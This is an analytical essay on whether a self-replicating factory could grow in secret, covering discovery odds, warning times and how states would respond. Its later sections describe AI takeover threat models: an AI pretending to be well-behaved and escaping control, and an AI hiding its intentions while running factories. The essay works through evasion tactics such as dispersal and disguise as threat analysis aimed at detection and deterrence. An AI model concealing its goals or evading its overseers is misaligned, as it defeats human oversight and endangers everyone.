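From 1964 China built a second industrial base in its mountainous interior, in case the United States or the Soviet Union attacked the coast and the north-east. This programme, the Third Front, took roughly 40 percent of the country's investment in new construction until it wound down around 1980. Planners called for factories to be built near mountains, spread out and hidden, in caves if necessary. Project 816 was part of the programme. The Second Automobile Works had more than 20 plants scattered along valleys for about 30 kilometres.

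In *The Third Front* (1988), the economist Barry Naughton estimated that China's industrial output was 10 to 15 percent lower than it would have been if the money had gone to better locations. This is close to the German loss, but the Chinese estimate includes the effects of rushed planning, missing railways and political turmoil as well as dispersal.

Even a moderate loss of efficiency compounds when a factory grows by reinvesting its output. If dispersal means that a factory needs 20 percent more machinery for the same output, a doubling time of 12 months becomes 14.4, and 34 doublings take about 41 years instead of 34. After 20 years, the dispersed factory would be only a tenth the size of one on a single site.

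### The chance that every site stays hidden

If each of *N* sites has an independent chance *p* of discovery in a year, the probability that all of them stay hidden for the year is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of being found, the probability that all of them stay hidden falls below one half at 69 sites. It is 37 percent for 100 sites and about 0.004 percent for 1,000.

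A growing factory also has to survive more than one year. The table assumes that the factory starts with one site and doubles its number of sites every year.

| Year | Sites | None found since the start, at 1% per site per year | None found since the start, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 64 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 128 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 512 | 0.003% | 36% |
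| 12 | 2,048 | Practically zero | 2% |

Making each site ten times harder to find delays discovery by only 3.3 doublings, because that many doublings multiply the number of sites by about ten. Faster growth helps the owner more, because it leaves less time for someone to find each site. If the number of sites doubled every week, the factory could have between 1,000 and 2,000 sites before discovery became more likely than not. This assumes that growing so fast would not make a site easier to notice.

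Nobody has measured how likely a factory of this kind is to be discovered. Iran's Amad Plan is a rough comparison: 9 of its 20 main sites went unnoticed for about 15 years. If each site's discovery was independent of the others, each had about a 5 percent chance of being found per year. At that rate, the chance that 100 sites would all stay hidden for a year is 0.6 percent. But Iran was being watched unusually closely, and most of the work had stopped by 2003.

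### Informers and shared methods

Real sites share people, suppliers, designs and computer networks, so their chances of discovery are not independent. This dependence can make a first discovery less likely. Suppose each of 100 sites still has a 1 percent chance of discovery, but only through one informer who knows about all of them. The chance that all 100 stay hidden is then 99 percent, compared with 37 percent if the sites were independent. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, outsiders learn of every site at once.

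Most programmes would face both kinds of risk. If half of each site's 1 percent annual risk of discovery came from its own surroundings and half from an informer who could expose every site, the chance of all 100 sites staying hidden for a year would be about 60 percent. If the full 1 percent came from each site's surroundings, adding a 5 percent risk from such an informer would lower the chance from 37 to 35 percent. The informer would add little to the chance that at least one site is found, but would greatly increase the number likely to be found.

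Shared methods also make the other sites easier to find after the first discovery, because an analyst who has seen one site knows what roofs, cooling equipment and deliveries to look for. If that raised the yearly chance of finding each of the other 99 sites from 1 percent to 20 percent, investigators would expect to find about 20 of them in the following year. The owner could make every site different, but would then lose the savings of repeating a design.

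The National Academies note that a state could tell workers only what they need to know and deceive them about the purpose of a site. That limits what one informer can reveal. But dispersed sites that can't make everything themselves must exchange parts, so some person or computer must have a record of where the shipments go. Making every site self-sufficient would remove most of that traffic, but each site would then have to be at least as large as the smallest complete factory.

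### Doubling the number of sites

An owner might try to keep every site below 10 MW, roughly the threshold at which analysts have been able to recognise data centres in satellite images. That would limit a factory that doubles every year to about 9,100 tonnes of machinery per site. Starting from one tonne, it would fill the first site after 13 doublings and then need twice as many sites every year. If each site has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each year, counted from when the first one fills up, discovery becomes more likely than not when the factory has about 64 sites and weighs nearly 600,000 tonnes. It would still be almost 15 doublings short of the scale of world industry.

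At 17 billion tonnes, the factory would need about 1.9 million sites, or one for every 80 square kilometres of the Earth's land. Nearly a million of them would have to open during the last doubling. A factory that doubled every week could have only about 175 tonnes at each site, so it would need 97 million sites.

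## What scale would be decisive, and how much warning discovery would leave

Discovery comes in time only if other states can act before the factory reaches decisive scale, the size at which its owner could use it to overpower them or they could no longer stop it. That size depends on what the owner wants from the factory. Matching world industry would take about 20 billion tonnes of machinery, while making one overwhelming weapon might take only a few thousand tonnes.

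### Four meanings of decisive scale

A factory that started at one tonne would have to double 34 times to match all the world's industry, assuming its machines were no better than today's. If each tonne produced ten times as much as a tonne of ordinary machinery, 2 billion tonnes would be enough, which would take 3.3 fewer doublings.

Forethought treats half of world output as the point beyond which a country could outgrow all the others even if it stopped trading with them. Davidson's essay also considers a company that buys $1 trillion of physical capital and tries to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. To do so in nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson would bet against such fast growth soon after AI matches human abilities, though he later added that further progress in software could make it more plausible. Whatever its growth rate,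 the company would be far too large to keep secret even at the start, when it had a four-hundredth of the capital it was aiming for.

Matching the world's military effort takes much less industry. According to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military budgets, the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or 2.5 percent of its total output. A factory with 2.5 percent of the world's machinery would weigh 500 million tonnes, 5.3 doublings short of the world's 20 billion. But military budgets also pay for troops, fuel and maintenance. SIPRI's *Arms production and military services* puts the arms revenues of the 100 largest arms companies at $679 billion in 2024, about 0.6 percent of world output. A factory with that share of the world's machinery would weigh about 120 million tonnes and need two fewer doublings. The true share of arms production is somewhat higher,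 because smaller companies make weapons too.

This standard assumes that the factory's weapons are about as good as everyone else's and that nobody else increases production. Ukraine spent an estimated 40 percent of its output on its armed forces in 2025, up from 3.7 percent in 2016. If the whole world spent the same share, military spending would rise 16-fold and the factory would need four more doublings to match it. Other states also already have large stocks of weapons, so the owner would have to pause growth to build an arsenal, or let the factory grow until it could build one quickly.

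A single overwhelming weapon would need the least industry and the best technology. A plant that enriches enough uranium for about ten bombs a year runs on 300 kilowatts, but nine states already have nuclear weapons and none dominates the rest. A decisive weapon would have to do more, such as disarm a nuclear-armed rival before it could retaliate. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make such a strike reliable. Nobody could test it in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or keep their controls off computer networks.

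Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, discusses one such plan, in which miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launchers. He thinks the drones would probably miss some launchers, possibly leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Rodriguez makes the same point in an interview summary, where a first strike that is 95 percent effective against 1,000 warheads would still leave 50. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the factory's owner could outproduce the rest of the world without being able to dominate it.

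A factory could become too large or too spread out to destroy without any advantage in weapons. Suppose other states could destroy at most 1,000 sites, and the owner limits each site to 10 megawatts of power use. The factory would have more sites than they could destroy once its total power use exceeded 10 gigawatts. This threshold assumes that the surviving parts can rebuild the rest. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of the factory would set it back 3.3 doublings, and one that destroyed 99 percent would set it back 6.6. If the factory doubled every week, it could recover from the larger strike in less than seven weeks.

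### Warning time at each doubling time

The warning time is *T* × log₂(*S*/*D*), where *T* is the doubling time, *S* the decisive mass and *D* the mass at discovery. If others discover the factory when its power use reaches *P*, and *E* is its embodied energy, then *D* is *PT*/(*E* × ln 2) and the warning time becomes

*T* × log₂(*S* × *E* × ln 2 / (*P* × *T*)).

The table uses an embodied energy of 50 megajoules per kilogram and assumes that others discover the factory at 100 MW, which would be difficult to hide from satellites.

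| Doubling time | Mass at discovery (tonnes) | Warning before 20 billion tonnes | Before 500 million tonnes | Before 120 million tonnes | Before 1,000 sites of 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 91,000 | 17.7 years | 12.4 years | 10.4 years | 6.6 years |
| One month | 7,600 | 21 months | 16 months | 14 months | 6.6 months |
| One week | 1,700 | 23 weeks | 18 weeks | 16 weeks | 6.6 weeks |
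| One day | 250 | 26 days | 21 days | 19 days | 6.6 days |

A weapon that took only 10,000 tonnes of industry to build could be ready before the factory was discovered. A factory that doubled yearly would pass that mass more than three years before it reached 100 MW. One that doubled weekly would reach 100 MW first, but with only two and a half weeks of warning.

The next table starts from the monthly case, with 21 months of warning before 20 billion tonnes, and changes one input at a time.

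| Input | Starting value | Warning if ten times lower | Warning if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive mass | 20 billion tonnes | 18 months | 25 months |
| Embodied energy | 50 MJ per kilogram | 18 months | 25 months |
| Power use at discovery | 100 MW | 25 months | 18 months |
| Doubling time | 1 month | 2.5 months | 15 years |

A tenfold change in the decisive mass, the embodied energy or the power threshold changes the warning by 3.3 doublings, or about 3.3 months. Even if all three were wrong by a factor of ten in the owner's favour, the warning would still be more than 11 months. A tenfold error in the doubling time alone could reduce it to about 11 weeks. Better sensors and better estimates of the world's machinery would therefore help much less than knowing how fast the factory can copy itself.

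If the doubling time shrinks as the factory gains experience, the warning shrinks much more than the total growth time, because discovery comes after the slow early doublings. When costs halve with every three doublings of production, a one-tonne seed takes 4.8 years to reach 17 billion tonnes, but only a little over three months of that comes after it passes 100 MW. If no doubling can take less than six weeks, the warning rises to about 2.4 years. The warning therefore depends more on the limit to how fast the mature factory can grow than on how fast the seed starts.

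### The delay before anyone recognises it

These figures assume that somebody recognises the factory as soon as it reaches 100 MW. Among past secret programmes, China's missile silos became public within about a year of the start of construction and Natanz after about two, while Iraq's enrichment programme stayed hidden for about nine. Such delays can arise partly because nobody has the job of looking, as is the case for self-replicating factories today. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies* explains that governments made no particular effort to have the IAEA search for nuclear work outside the inspection system, because they assumed national intelligence agencies would catch it.

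If a factory doubled yearly, a two-year delay in recognising it would reduce the warning before it reached the scale of world industry from 17.7 years to 15.7. With the same delay, a factory that doubled monthly would reach that scale nearly three months before anyone recognised it.

The monthly result is too pessimistic, because a factory of that size growing at that pace would use more than ten times as much power as the world does now. The delay must be shorter for a fast-growing factory than for a plant that stays the same size. If governments were certain to recognise the factory by the time it used 10 gigawatts, the delay could last at most 6.6 doublings, which would leave about 15 months of warning in the monthly case and 11 years in the yearly one.

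The historical delays also begin when construction starts, whereas a one-tonne seed that doubled yearly would take more than 16 years to reach 100 MW and might attract attention well before then.

### How fast growth would have to be to outrun a response

The table gives the doubling time at which the factory would reach decisive scale just as other states were able to act. Faster growth would favour the owner. Each column is for a different length of time between the factory reaching 100 MW and effective action by other states, including any delay in recognising the factory.

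| Decisive scale | Action within 6 months | Within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tonnes | 8 days | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 500 million tonnes | 10 days | 7 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 120 million tonnes | 12 days | 8 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 1,000 sites of 10 MW | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 31 weeks |

Israel bombed Syria's reactor about six months after confirming what it was, which is a precedent for the first column. Two years is faster than most cases on record, and four years would allow two for recognition and two for response.

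In Binder's accounts, working industry that reinvests everything doubles every 9 to 14 months. That is slower than every figure in the table, so a factory built from today's technology would leave other states enough time to respond, if they used it. Lackner and Wendt's desert machines, which double every three to six months, could outrun a two-year response only at the fast end of that range, and only if spreading across 1,000 sites were enough to protect them. A factory would need a doubling time of less than five weeks to reach the scale of world industry within those two years, and no published design for a complete factory achieves that without molecular machines.

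### What other states would have to do

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a cheat who expects to gain more from cheating than he loses by being caught. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews how this argument held up over the following four decades. Iklé had expected world opinion to produce little action, partly because the public forgets quickly. He also saw that restoring the earlier military balance was a weak penalty, since it would leave a cheat no worse off than before he cheated. The owner of a seed factory might likewise decide that the risk was worth taking if the only penalty were losing the factory.

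Governments would need to establish who controlled the factory and what it was for, and persuade others that they were right. Roberts shows that this can be hard even for the United States. In the 1980s, its allies doubted its claims that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. In the 1990s, critics disputed that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that allies sometimes find it easier to argue about evidence than to help punish someone. They could easily dispute the purpose of a factory that made only furnaces and machine tools.

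States would then have to agree on what to do, and those in no immediate danger may have little interest in acting. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern countries did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries did little about Iraq's. Even sustained pressure may not stop the work. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that Iran openly accumulated enriched uranium through years of diplomacy. Slow talks would help the factory's owner much more than they helped Iran, because a factory that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

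Writers on AI have examined a similar problem. Under the proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a country that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that rivals would have limited knowledge of each other's projects and could not be sure of the retaliation. *Refining MAIM*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, adds that there is no clear threshold that would trigger an attack. An exponentially growing factory presents the same difficulty, because it looks much the same after each doubling as it did before.

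States might also lack the means to attack the factory when they needed them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that governments may be too slow to develop methods of sabotage. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. This is more reassuring for data centres, which they already watch, than for an unfamiliar kind of factory. If the owner protected the factory well against sabotage, other states might have to rely on missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the equivalent situation in AI dangerously unstable.

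Willingness to attack could be the hardest part if the owner had nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when other countries bombed their secret nuclear sites. Delaney considers whether China would attack American AI projects if it expected American AI to leave it powerless. He estimates about a 60 percent chance that China would delay the projects by at least six months, and about a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Allowing for doubt about whether China would expect to lose its power at all, he puts the whole sequence at roughly 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgements about a different technology, but they suggest that other states might act against a nuclear-armed owner and still fail to stop it.

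The owner could use the same period to make the response take longer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: making the attack unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards. A factory owner could do all three by dispersing the machinery, threatening nuclear retaliation, and promising to share the products.

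### The case for acting early

One objection is that states don't need to defeat a factory the size of world industry. In the cases above, the factory would weigh between 250 and 91,000 tonnes when discovered. A single air raid might destroy it, or suppliers might stop its growth by refusing to sell it chips.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) gives a theoretical reason to expect early action. In its model of military build-ups, a country whose rivals can see everything it does will not try to shift the balance of power quickly, because the rivals would attack first. The threat works because military investments take time to pay off (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance). Nuclear weapons, for example, can take many years to build, and a stronger country can strike during that time. A seed factory whose owner reinvests everything would give rivals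 even longer to strike, because it makes no weapons until it stops growing.

The model also shows why secrecy makes war more likely. If a country can hide its build-up, it may hope to finish before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack on weak evidence, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 2003. They could therefore attack an ordinary factory because they mistake it for a fast-growing one.

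A self-replicating factory would take little military force to destroy while it was small, but the evidence that it was dangerous would also be weakest then. A 100 MW site uses no more power than a large data centre, and its owner may have broken no law. If governments spent six months debating the evidence, a factory that doubled every month would grow 64-fold, from about 7,600 tonnes to nearly 490,000, and be harder to destroy. One that doubled yearly would grow by only 41 percent, so governments would have time to wait for better evidence.

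Limiting the factory's size and verifying the limit through inspections would be less drastic than an attack. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on arms control, notes that physically large things are easier to monitor, which would make such a limit easier to verify. But inspections can also reveal military weaknesses, and a list of sites to inspect can be used as a list of targets. An owner who feared an attack might refuse inspections for that reason alone, even if the factory were harmless.

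*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience as a way to deter conflict over advanced AI. Faced with a growing factory, other states could apply this by making themselves harder to overpower, for example by protecting their nuclear forces, which would raise the decisive scale. If they became ten times harder to overpower, the factory would need 3.3 more doublings to reach that scale. This would give them more than three extra years if the factory doubled yearly, but only 23 extra days if it doubled weekly.

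## Growing in secret compared with growing in the open

A state that owns a fifth of the world's industry would need 2.3 doublings to match the whole world's current industry, while a one-tonne seed would need about 34. Starting from a hidden seed instead of existing factories would therefore add about 32 doublings, which would take 32 years if each takes a year and about seven months if each takes a week.

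The last column of the table gives the doubling time needed to reach 20 billion tonnes within six months, a typical lead in the AI scenarios below. The rows for companies assume that a given share of the world's physical capital, which totals roughly $400 trillion, includes the same share of the world's machinery.

| Starting point | Machinery (tonnes) | Doublings to 20 billion tonnes | Doubling time needed to get there in six months |
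|---|---|---|---|
| State with a fifth of world industry | 4 billion | 2.3 | 11 weeks |
| State with 1 percent | 200 million | 6.6 | 4 weeks |
| Company with $1 trillion of capital | 50 million | 8.6 | 3 weeks |
| Company with $250 billion of capital | 12.5 million | 10.6 | 17 days |
| Large hidden seed | 100,000 | 17.6 | 10 days |
| Small hidden seed | 1 | 34.2 | 5 days |

A state would gain very little machinery during the years it could keep the factory hidden. A factory that doubled every year would take more than 16 years to grow from one tonne to 91,000 tonnes, at which point it would use 100 megawatts and be difficult to hide. A government could buy that much machinery for less than $1 billion at $5 to $10 a kilogram, the price assumed earlier for steelworks equipment, or for about $9 billion at $100 a kilogram. Growing it in secret makes more sense if the machines are of a new kind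 that nobody sells.

The seed also has to grow faster than the rest of the world's industry. If AI enabled every economy to double yearly, a seed that doubled yearly would stay at one twenty-billionth of the world's machinery. A seed that doubled monthly would complete 11 more doublings a year than the rest of the world and catch up in about three years.

A state could grow a secret factory alongside its open industry, because a one-tonne seed is cheap compared with a national economy. But if the open industry doubled every year, the seed would have to double at least every 25 days to reach the scale of world industry before the open industry did. No published design for a complete factory doubles that fast without molecular machines.

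### Bostrom's covert preparation phase

Secrecy has a different purpose in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom describes how an AI system might take over the world in four phases. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes on the chapter. First, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. Second, the system takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable than people. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be well-behaved and, if necessary, escapes human control. The fourth phase, overt implementation, begins once the system is too powerful to need secrecy.

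An AI needs no land, ore or power to hide its intentions from its programmers. Bostrom also imagines hidden machines, but these are microscopic replicators that are spread too thinly around the world for anyone to detect and begin making weapons at a preset time.

If replicators were fast enough, starting small would cause little delay. According to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, Drexler claims that molecular manufacturing could include production systems that double their capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). At that rate, 32 extra doublings would take less than four days, if heat and shortages of materials did not slow growth.

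Somebody would have to invent a self-replicating factory before it could grow. In a 1997 mailing-list exchange titled *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom thought the first power with advanced nanotechnology would probably gain control of the world. Carl Feynman replied that engineers would have to build a series of machines, each used to make slightly better ones, and that every stage would take thousands of years of work by good scientists. He argued that nobody would get through all the stages "alone and in secret", because each would be valuable in itself. He expected other countries to have years of experience with cruder weapons before anyone built the most advanced ones.

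AI systems that could do the work of thousands of scientists would weaken Feynman's argument, because far fewer people would need to know about the project. The AI systems would still need laboratories, and some experiments cannot go faster no matter how many researchers are available.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI system that does not age could prefer a restrained, covert approach. Such a system might be willing to wait the 34 years that a seed doubling yearly would take to reach the scale of world industry. But over those decades other developers would probably build more capable systems, and the rest of the economy might grow as fast as the seed.

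### Outgrowing the world openly

Davidson's essay for Forethought makes the case for growing in full view. If two countries both double their output every 30 years, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. But Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all the work, because more output would pay for more artificial workers, who would produce more output. He models each country's output as

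*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, and one country starts with twice the output of another. The larger initially grows at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5 percent. The larger has three times the output of the smaller after five years, 11 times after nine years, and about 100 times after 9.9 years. Its output would become infinite at ten years, so physical limits must slow its growth before then.

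The same formula gives a one-tonne seed an initial growth rate four billion times lower than that of a state with four billion tonnes of machinery. This understates the seed's growth rate, because the seed could use technology that the wider economy had already developed. But if growth speeds up with size, whoever is already large still has an advantage.

Trade weakens the argument for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore sets the threshold at half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and he thinks the United States could pass half alone by leading in AI. No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would reduce output. But if output fell to a third of its previous level in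 every country, each country's share would stay the same.

Davidson worries more that other countries would copy the leader's technology. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling robots, chips and AI services abroad, even though those sales would make the country richer. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could profit by helping German manufacturers build robots, for example, but those robots would build more robots in Germany.

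He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance might make that effort by extending today's restrictions on chip exports, or a small group might make it after seizing power. A hidden factory would give rivals no machines to copy, but its owner would lose most of the benefits of trade.

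Nuclear-armed rivals could still deter a country whose economy had outgrown theirs. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out in a reply to Davidson that the American economy is already 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers a much lower threshold for military dominance. It suggests that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, which would be enough. A state that began level with its rival would need only one extra doubling. The 30-year figure may come from how long output has usually taken to double, but a country can have twice another's output because it has twice as many people, without better technology.

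### What a lead of a few months might achieve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, is much less worried about copying. In his replies to Davidson, he argues that if AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster than usual, people elsewhere would still need months or years to take its products apart and learn to make them. By then the products would be obsolete. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary military progress.

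Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. A company might do the same by selling software, drugs and films and using the money to buy materials and labour for a self-sustaining robot economy. His earlier AI Impacts essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, sketches how one project could get 0.3 to 3 years ahead of everyone else.

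Davidson replies that other countries would have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader's own companies, so they could also copy faster. He expects rapid improvement in AI software to level off eventually, which would let rivals' AI catch up while the factories were still growing. Companies with essential knowledge, such as ASML, could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and work with a competitor.

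Their main disagreement is about how fast physical industry could grow. Davidson thinks the most plausible route for a single company starts with a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that initially double in number about once a month. At that rate, the company would have time for only six of the 10.6 doublings it needs to match the rest of the world's capital, though it could fit in more if the doubling time shrank. He would still bet against this route working.

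Secrecy could in principle protect the leader from the attack or embargo that Kokotajlo rules out. But the company he describes depends on selling products and buying materials around the world, so it would have to hide its plans while trading openly.

Rivals might fail to stop open growth even if they understood it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated two competing economies, with the leader starting 3 to 24 months ahead, and tracked their technology, use of AI, hardware and income under thousands of assumptions. In about a fifth of the simulations, conditions favoured the follower catching up. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years.

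These percentages are not forecasts, because they could have been very different if Sytsma had chosen another range for one parameter. A technological lead reinforces itself when this parameter is positive. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of cases, and those cases produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps.

The simulations are more informative about the effects of delay. Sytsma simulated a follower that acted only once the leader had five times its income. When the technological lead reinforced itself, even the strongest restrictions on chips, supply chains and other inputs prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12 percent of cases. The restrictions worked better when the lead came from reinvesting income. The model does not include military attacks.

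### Growth that looks like ordinary business

An owner could also build the factory in the open and hide its purpose by describing it as an ordinary robot manufacturer. The owner could then buy parts openly, connect the factory to the public grid and start with millions of tonnes of machinery.

A factory disguised as an ordinary robot manufacturer would grow more slowly, because robot manufacturers normally sell their robots. If the factory sells a share *s* of the output it could otherwise use to expand, its growth rate falls to 1 − *s* times the maximum. A factory that could double every year would take two years to double if it sold half of that output, and five years if it sold four-fifths. The owner could sell the robots to companies it secretly controlled, but those companies would need convincing accounts and customers.

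The table lists signs that could distinguish such a factory from a successful business.

| Evidence | Ordinary manufacturer | Disguised self-replicating factory |
|---|---|---|
| Where its products go | Mostly to independent customers | Mostly to its own sites or related companies |
| Where its new equipment comes from | Mostly from outside suppliers | Increasingly from its own workshops |
| What it makes | A limited range of products | More and more of its own furnaces, tools and power equipment |
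| What happens when sales fall | Expansion usually slows | Expansion continues |

Each sign could have an innocent explanation. A new company may spend years expanding before it makes a profit, and a large one may make its own equipment to save money. The combination would be harder to explain, especially if power use kept rising while equipment purchases and sales stayed flat. Tax records, supplier accounts and electricity bills would be better evidence of this than satellite images, but foreign governments might not be able to get those records.

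A country's mix of industries could reveal that it was growing at full speed, because it would make far more machinery, as in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Sytsma recommends monitoring how fast countries put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware and how much AI improves with use. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses measuring whether capital is becoming truly self-replicating.

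These signs would be less useful if many countries adopted self-replicating factories. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, argues that competition would make it hard for countries to hold back from fast growth. One more factory that doubled yearly would then attract little attention, but it would not grow relative to rivals expanding at the same rate.

### States, companies and AI systems

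What an owner must hide depends on what it can already do openly.

| Actor | What it must hide | From whom | What it can do openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The site, or its military purpose | Foreign governments, and perhaps its own public | Expand national industry |
| Company | The purpose, spending and ownership | Its own government, foreign governments, investors and staff | Run a growing manufacturing business |
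| AI system acting without its owners' consent | Its intentions, and any money or machines it secretly controls | Its owners first, then every government | Manage factories for its owners |

A state can order domestic suppliers to keep quiet and can often refuse foreign inspections. But a large state has the least need for a small seed, because it already has a lot of industry. A small state with 0.1 percent of world industry is only ten doublings from the present world total, so it too would grow much faster openly if others left it alone. Its main reason for secrecy would be fear of attack, particularly if it had no nuclear weapons.

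A company cannot keep its own government out so easily. It needs permits for land and power, and officials can audit its accounts or search its buildings. Davidson notes that a company would be better than a country at avoiding trades that help its rivals, but its government would have strong security reasons to intervene. A company would therefore do better to disguise its factory than to hide it, unless its government was helping.

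An AI system acting without its owners' consent would have the strongest reason for secrecy, because the owners could shut it down if they found out. It would start without a factory and would need people or companies to buy land and sign contracts for it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than humans could defeat humanity if their numbers and resources came to rival humanity's. It would be extremely difficult to acquire physical resources on that scale in secret.

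But an AI system might not need a hidden factory. If its owners put it in charge of automated factories they had built openly, it would have to hide only its intentions, as in Bostrom's covert phase. Governments could know the location, size and power use of every factory and still not know that the system running them planned to take control.
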